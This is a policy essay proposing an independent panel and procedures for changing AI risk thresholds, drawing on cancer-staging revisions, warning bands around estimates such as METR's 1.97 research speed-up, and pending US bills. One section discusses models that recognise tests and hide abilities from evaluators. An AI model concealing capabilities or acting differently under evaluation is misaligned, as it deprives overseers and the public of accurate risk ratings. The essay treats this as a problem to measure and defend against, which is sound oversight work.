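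The Oxford memo by Caputo and colleagues goes further and proposes tiers that all companies would share, based on the likelihood and severity of harm. In their example, an 85% chance of minor harm and a 1% chance of serious harm might both be acceptable, while a 95% chance of minor harm and a 5% chance of serious harm might both be unacceptable. Where a risk can't be quantified, specialists would describe harmful scenarios. The top tier would apply if a scenario could happen in full, and lower tiers would apply if only part of it could.

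Shared tiers would end the current mismatch between companies' thresholds. However, the memo leaves the cutoffs blank and contains little about how to change them later.

### Six rules for changing a threshold

The staging cases suggest the following procedure. The periods in it are matters of judgement.

1. A standing panel, which developers neither appoint nor pay directly, approves every change to a threshold.
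2. Each proposal states its evidence, including a trial in which several assessors apply the new wording to the same models. Relaxing a threshold takes two independent studies. Tightening one takes a single credible finding, but the change lapses after a year unless further evidence supports it.
3. The panel reviews every threshold every six months and publishes drafts 60 days ahead. In an emergency it can tighten a threshold within days.
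4. For a year after any change, developers rate new models under both the old and new wording.
5. Developers re-rate earlier models that people still use, and keep the original rating beside the new one.
6. Developers publish the scores beneath each rating, with their error ranges and the versions of the tests.

The nasopharyngeal revision is the best precedent for the panel because it had a second study, a mixed panel and a final evidence review. Its weakness is that, as in the bowel and thyroid revisions, some of the people who produced the evidence also helped judge it.

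Newman, Raman and colleagues (2025), in *How to Say No to the Next AI Release*, argue that AI companies should not be the only ones deciding what is safe enough, since food and drug regulators long ago stopped letting manufacturers do so. They also doubt that cross-industry initiatives are independent, because the leading developers provide nearly all the money. Pistillo is less concerned about industry involvement. He wants standards bodies to define "precursory capabilities", the component skills that come before a dangerous ability, but suggests that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, could build an initial consensus first.

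Both can have what they want if different people do the drafting and the deciding. Developers' staff know the models best, just as the hospitals that contribute lung cancer data know their patients, so they should draft wording and present evidence but not vote. A levy that a regulator collects and passes on would keep the funding more independent than direct grants, which drug companies have used to help fund the lung cancer project.

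The trial in rule 2 is a lesson from the tumour deposits, which experienced pathologists often classified differently. Pistillo cites UK government guidance that thresholds should rest on specific, testable observations, so that several observers with the same information would agree. A panel could measure that agreement by giving five assessors the same files on ten models, asking each to apply the proposed wording, and calculating κ as the pathologists did. If agreement were poor, the wording would go back for revision before anyone relied on it. Readers found the two meanings in Anthropic's February threshold only after it was in force.

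Relaxing a threshold should be harder than tightening it, because a threshold that is too strict makes a company run safeguards it doesn't need, while one that is too loose exposes the public to harm that may be irreversible. Caputo and colleagues make a similar proposal for safety buffers, the margins that keep a borderline model out of a lower tier. The higher the tier, the more evidence they would require to shrink its buffer.

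The risk is that thresholds will only ever get stricter. Overly strict rules can do harm, as the old age limit for thyroid cancer probably did by leading to needless treatment. The one-year expiry on tightening that has little evidence behind it is meant to stop needless rules from piling up.

Developers also need a definition of "relaxing", or they can call any change a clarification. A workable definition is that a change relaxes a threshold if it would move any already assessed model to a lower tier. Anthropic's May 2026 change to its novel weapons threshold probably meets this definition.

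In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz thinks that if a model technically crosses a threshold but seems harmless, the company will modify the threshold or find another way to ignore the crossing. He would prefer companies to honour the threshold anyway. A harmless crossing is only weak evidence that the threshold was too low. If five models crossed and none caused a catastrophe, the true chance of catastrophe per model could still be as high as 45%, because at that rate five harmless crossings in a row would happen about one time in twenty (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05).

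Fixed dates would restore the kind of deadline that the AJCC's panels lost under rolling release. The 60 days' notice matters more for Anthropic, which revises often, because it would give outsiders time for a trial run like the one on the first breast cancer tables.

The emergency power has to work quickly, since OpenAI took only 25 days to go from suspecting that Astra was Critical to confirming it.

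Double reporting takes less work for AI than for cancer. A registry has to stage thousands of patients twice, while a developer releases only a few models a year and can usually apply both wordings of a threshold to one set of test results.

Re-rating older models raises a difficulty that cancer registries don't have. A patient's tumour at diagnosis is fixed, but a released model can become more dangerous when someone builds better tools around it or finds a way past its safeguards. Caputo and colleagues therefore want companies to reassess released systems, and suggest grouping older models with similar training so that one can represent the rest. A developer should also check whether a new rating comes from a change in the model's abilities or in the threshold's wording. If a 2025 model moves up a tier in 2026, the developer can test it with 2026 tools under the 2025 wording. If it still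 moves up, its abilities have changed; otherwise, the move came from the new wording, as in stage migration.

*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's commentary on that report, says Anthropic changed its earlier risk rating for known chemical and biological weapons after discovering an eleven-month gap in its filters. The blogger says the company did this quietly. A public register of ratings, with dates and reasons, would make such changes easy to find.

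Publishing scores may help attackers or rivals, which is a fair objection to rule 6. The panel could see exact scores immediately, while the public sees rounded scores at first and the full record six months later. A later panel that moves a cutpoint could use that record to regroup old models, as cancer registries can regroup old cases using recorded tumour sizes.

### An estimate of 1.97 against a threshold of 2

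Anthropic said in its public August report that AI had not yet doubled the pace of its research, while METR calculated that one indicator in the private version implied a factor of 1.97. According to Brinsa, METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

A warning band would have made the choice of phrase matter less. The band is a range just below the threshold in which a developer has to act before it is sure the model has reached the threshold. Its width should depend on measurement error, as Caputo and colleagues propose for their buffers.

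Nobody has published an error range for the 1.97. For illustration it can borrow the relative error of METR's separate estimate of 1.9, whose 95% interval ran from 1.5 to 2.8. On a logarithmic scale that interval is about 0.62 wide, which corresponds to a standard error of 0.16 (0.62 / 3.92). The chance that the true factor is 2 or more then follows from how many standard errors separate the estimate from 2:

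z = ln(2 / 1.97) / 0.16 ≈ 0.09, which gives a chance of about 46%.

If the panel starts the band where that chance reaches 10%, the lower edge is 2 × e^(−1.28 × 0.16), or about 1.63. The panel can then place several published estimates relative to the band, under the simplifying assumption that they all have the same relative error.

| Estimate | What it is | Chance that the true factor is 2 or more | Result |
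|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | METR's index analysis with other companies' models included | 1% | Below the band |
| 1.7 | Figure in an Anthropic system card | 15% | In the band |
| 1.9 | METR's main estimate, with unreleased models | 37% | In the band |
| 1.97 | Indicator in the private August report | 46% | In the band |

Lorica (2026) gives the 1.4 figure in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. Mowshowitz (2026) gives the 1.7 figure in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* and attributes it to the card for a Haiku model.

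When an estimate enters the band, the developer would have to tell the panel and the public within, say, two weeks, publish the range, and let outside assessors examine the evidence. It would also start preparing the safeguards for the next tier.

If the question is still open 60 days later, the rule for uncertainty applies. The developer treats the threshold as crossed unless the assessors can bring the chance that it has been crossed below 10%. With an estimate of 1.7, they could do this by cutting the error by about a fifth. With an estimate of 1.97, they would have to cut the error to about a thirteenth, which no current method could achieve, so Anthropic would have had to act as if it had met the threshold.

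That would have been reasonable, because the safeguards the company plans at this threshold are worth having a few months early. Anthropic and OpenAI have already acted on the same principle when they could not rule a threshold out, Anthropic with biological weapons and OpenAI with Astra. The difference is that outsiders would know the rule beforehand. Anthropic would also have had to publish its position in August, so people would not have learned it from a share prospectus in November.

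The band still leaves borderline cases, since an estimate of 1.62 falls below it while 1.64 falls inside. But the lower edge triggers only disclosure and preparation, so less depends on which side an estimate falls. A developer also benefits from measuring more precisely, because halving the error would raise the lower edge from 1.63 to about 1.8.

The choice of analysis is a bigger problem than the width of the band. Including other companies' models lowers METR's estimate from 1.9 to 1.4, which would take Anthropic out of the band. Brinsa notes that the interval of 1.5 to 2.8 covers only uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models. A panel would have to fix the set of models, the baseline period and the method before seeing the results, as the STAR-CAP team did for prostate cancer.

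### Few harms to learn from

Staging committees move a boundary when patient survival on either side of it differs from what the stages imply. AI thresholds for weapons have no comparable record of outcomes, and such a record would consist of the harms the thresholds are meant to prevent.

The closest thing to outcome data is a laboratory trial. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (February 2026), Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 153 novices either to use AI models or to work with the internet alone. Between June and August 2025, the participants attempted laboratory tasks that together model a virology workflow. The investigators did not know which group each participant was in.

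Only 5.2% of the AI group (four people) completed the core set of tasks, compared with 6.6% of the internet group (five people). The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks. The largest gap was in growing cells, where 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without, a difference just short of statistical significance.

This is only partly reassuring about the models of mid-2025. So few people finished that a trial of this size would have had an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if about 22% of the AI group had finished, more than three times the internet group's rate. A smaller effect could still matter a great deal if many people tried.

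Such evidence is also slow to produce. The trial's results appeared about eight months after its first session, in the same month that Anthropic assessed Opus 4.6. On the same schedule, a trial that began with today's models would produce results around August 2027.

Panels could still use such trials to calibrate quicker tests. If researchers repeated the same tasks every year and also gave the models the usual written tests, they would learn which written scores correlate with success in the lab. Medical researchers call a quick stand-in like this a surrogate endpoint. AI panels will have to accept some surrogates that the AJCC would reject, as it rejected prostate cancer calculators that predicted a rise in PSA instead of death.

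A panel could plausibly check a cybersecurity threshold against real incidents within a few years, but probably not a biological one. Caputo and colleagues expect minor cyber harms to appear before major ones, because attackers will break into weak systems first, and organisations already report many incidents. OpenAI's accidental break-in at Hugging Face is one such incident.

### Developers that grade themselves

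Hospitals stage their own patients, but they have little to gain from assigning one stage rather than another. An AI company that rates its model one tier lower may release it sooner and spend less on safeguards.

The evidence for a threshold judgement can be thin. For its February judgement on automated research, Anthropic relied on a survey of 16 employees because its standard tests could no longer distinguish between its models. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* cites earlier METR research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys.

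Later polls show the difficulty. According to Brinsa, Anthropic staff said on average in October that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster, while METR estimated that the models' progress had sped up about twofold. Cotra argues that both could be right. Better algorithms are only one source of progress, so they would need to arrive perhaps two to three times as fast to double the total. Finding them takes computing power for experiments as well as researchers' labour. If the two matter equally, labour has to speed up by the square of the speed-up in algorithms, or four to nine times, and by more as the easy ideas run out. If such different numbers can describe the same company, a staff survey can't establish whether it has crossed a threshold of 2.

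Outside assessors are the obvious remedy, and the terms they work under have improved within a few months. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic had the right to redact the review or veto its publication, but did neither. In its longer assessment of AI research, METR controlled the conclusions, though Anthropic decided what evidence readers could see. METR worked from records and interviews and did not ask to try the unreleased models.

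In October 2026 Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* announced that six METR staff would have access similar to an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The four organisations publish independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

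These arrangements largely solve the problem of access, but the company still controls the threshold. It can redraw the line after an assessor reports that a model has probably crossed it. Redactions also limit what anyone else can check. METR could say where a redaction affected its conclusions but not what had been redacted. Readers would have more to rely on if a panel bound to confidentiality read the full evidence, then published a rating and its members' votes.

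### Models that may behave differently under test

Unlike a tumour, which doesn't change size because a radiologist is measuring it, an AI model may behave differently if it recognises a test. Anthropic's August report lists as a limitation that this awareness may be more common than the company believes.

The comparison with cancer staging is weakest when a model can hide an ability, because every staging method assumes that a cancer doesn't react to being measured. Reporting results under both the old and new wordings of a threshold wouldn't help, since the model would appear to be below the threshold under both. Neither would adding more tests of the same kind.

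Some measures are harder for a model to distort. Testers can train a copy of the model on the dangerous task itself, which may bring out abilities that it does not show when merely asked. Records of real use also help, especially those from staff who rely on the model for difficult work. A panel could require at least one such measure for every rating and widen the warning band for any model that often seems to recognise tests.

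None of this measures how much ability remains hidden. Cancer doctors face a similar problem when a scan misses a small metastasis, but they can estimate how often this happens by comparing scans with surgical findings. No equivalent check exists for a model that successfully conceals an ability. Low scores alone should therefore never be enough to move a model down from the highest tiers.

### Thresholds that go out of date in months

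AI panels would not have to wait five years for follow-up, as the nasopharyngeal researchers did, but the capabilities they track would change much faster than cancer does. If time horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, the rate Kinniment and colleagues estimate, they will roughly triple in the six months between reviews.

Outside reviews already arrive late. METR's review of the February risk report covered only Opus 4.6 and weaker models, so it did not apply to Claude Mythos Preview, which was already in use when the review came out. Estimates also change as evaluators get more data. In Mowshowitz's account, counting Anthropic's recent unreleased models raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9. Cotra thinks the acceleration may compound, and that a naive extrapolation would imply superintelligence within a year.

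A panel can address some of this by defining thresholds in terms of abilities and listing the tests in a technical annex that it can update monthly. It can also rate models before release, including those the company keeps internal. But if Cotra's extrapolation is even roughly right, six months is too long to wait between meetings. The panel should then meet whenever the best score rises by a set amount, and at least every six months.

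### Who could run it

Europe has the beginnings of such a body in the scientific panel that can warn the European Commission about models below the AI Act's compute cutoff. The United States has nothing comparable yet, though Congress is considering several proposals. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes three. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations, let the government block dangerous models, and leave stronger state laws in place.

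| Proposal | Main differences |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | Sets no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Requires approval before an advanced model's release |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft, one Republican backer) | Puts government evaluators inside companies, makes developers liable for models' unintended actions against third parties, and allows limits on how fast capabilities grow |

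Any of the three regulators could host a panel. The MONITOR Act would need one most, because an official who approves releases needs a threshold that companies can't rewrite. The SAFE AI Act would give the panel the best access, but its speed limits would need an agreed unit of progress, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start. At the present rate, the time horizon would double five times in those 18 months, a 32-fold increase.

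A panel placed in government could come under political or industry pressure to loosen thresholds. Anthropic partly blamed its February retreat on governments that cared more about competitiveness than safety, and Caputo and colleagues warn that industry can capture regulators as well as auditors. Fixed terms for members, published votes and the higher standard of proof for relaxing a threshold would make it harder for a minister or a company to loosen one quietly.

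Developers could start following rules 4 to 6 without a law requiring it. Rating models under both wordings, re-rating older models and publishing scores would mostly use test results that developers already have.
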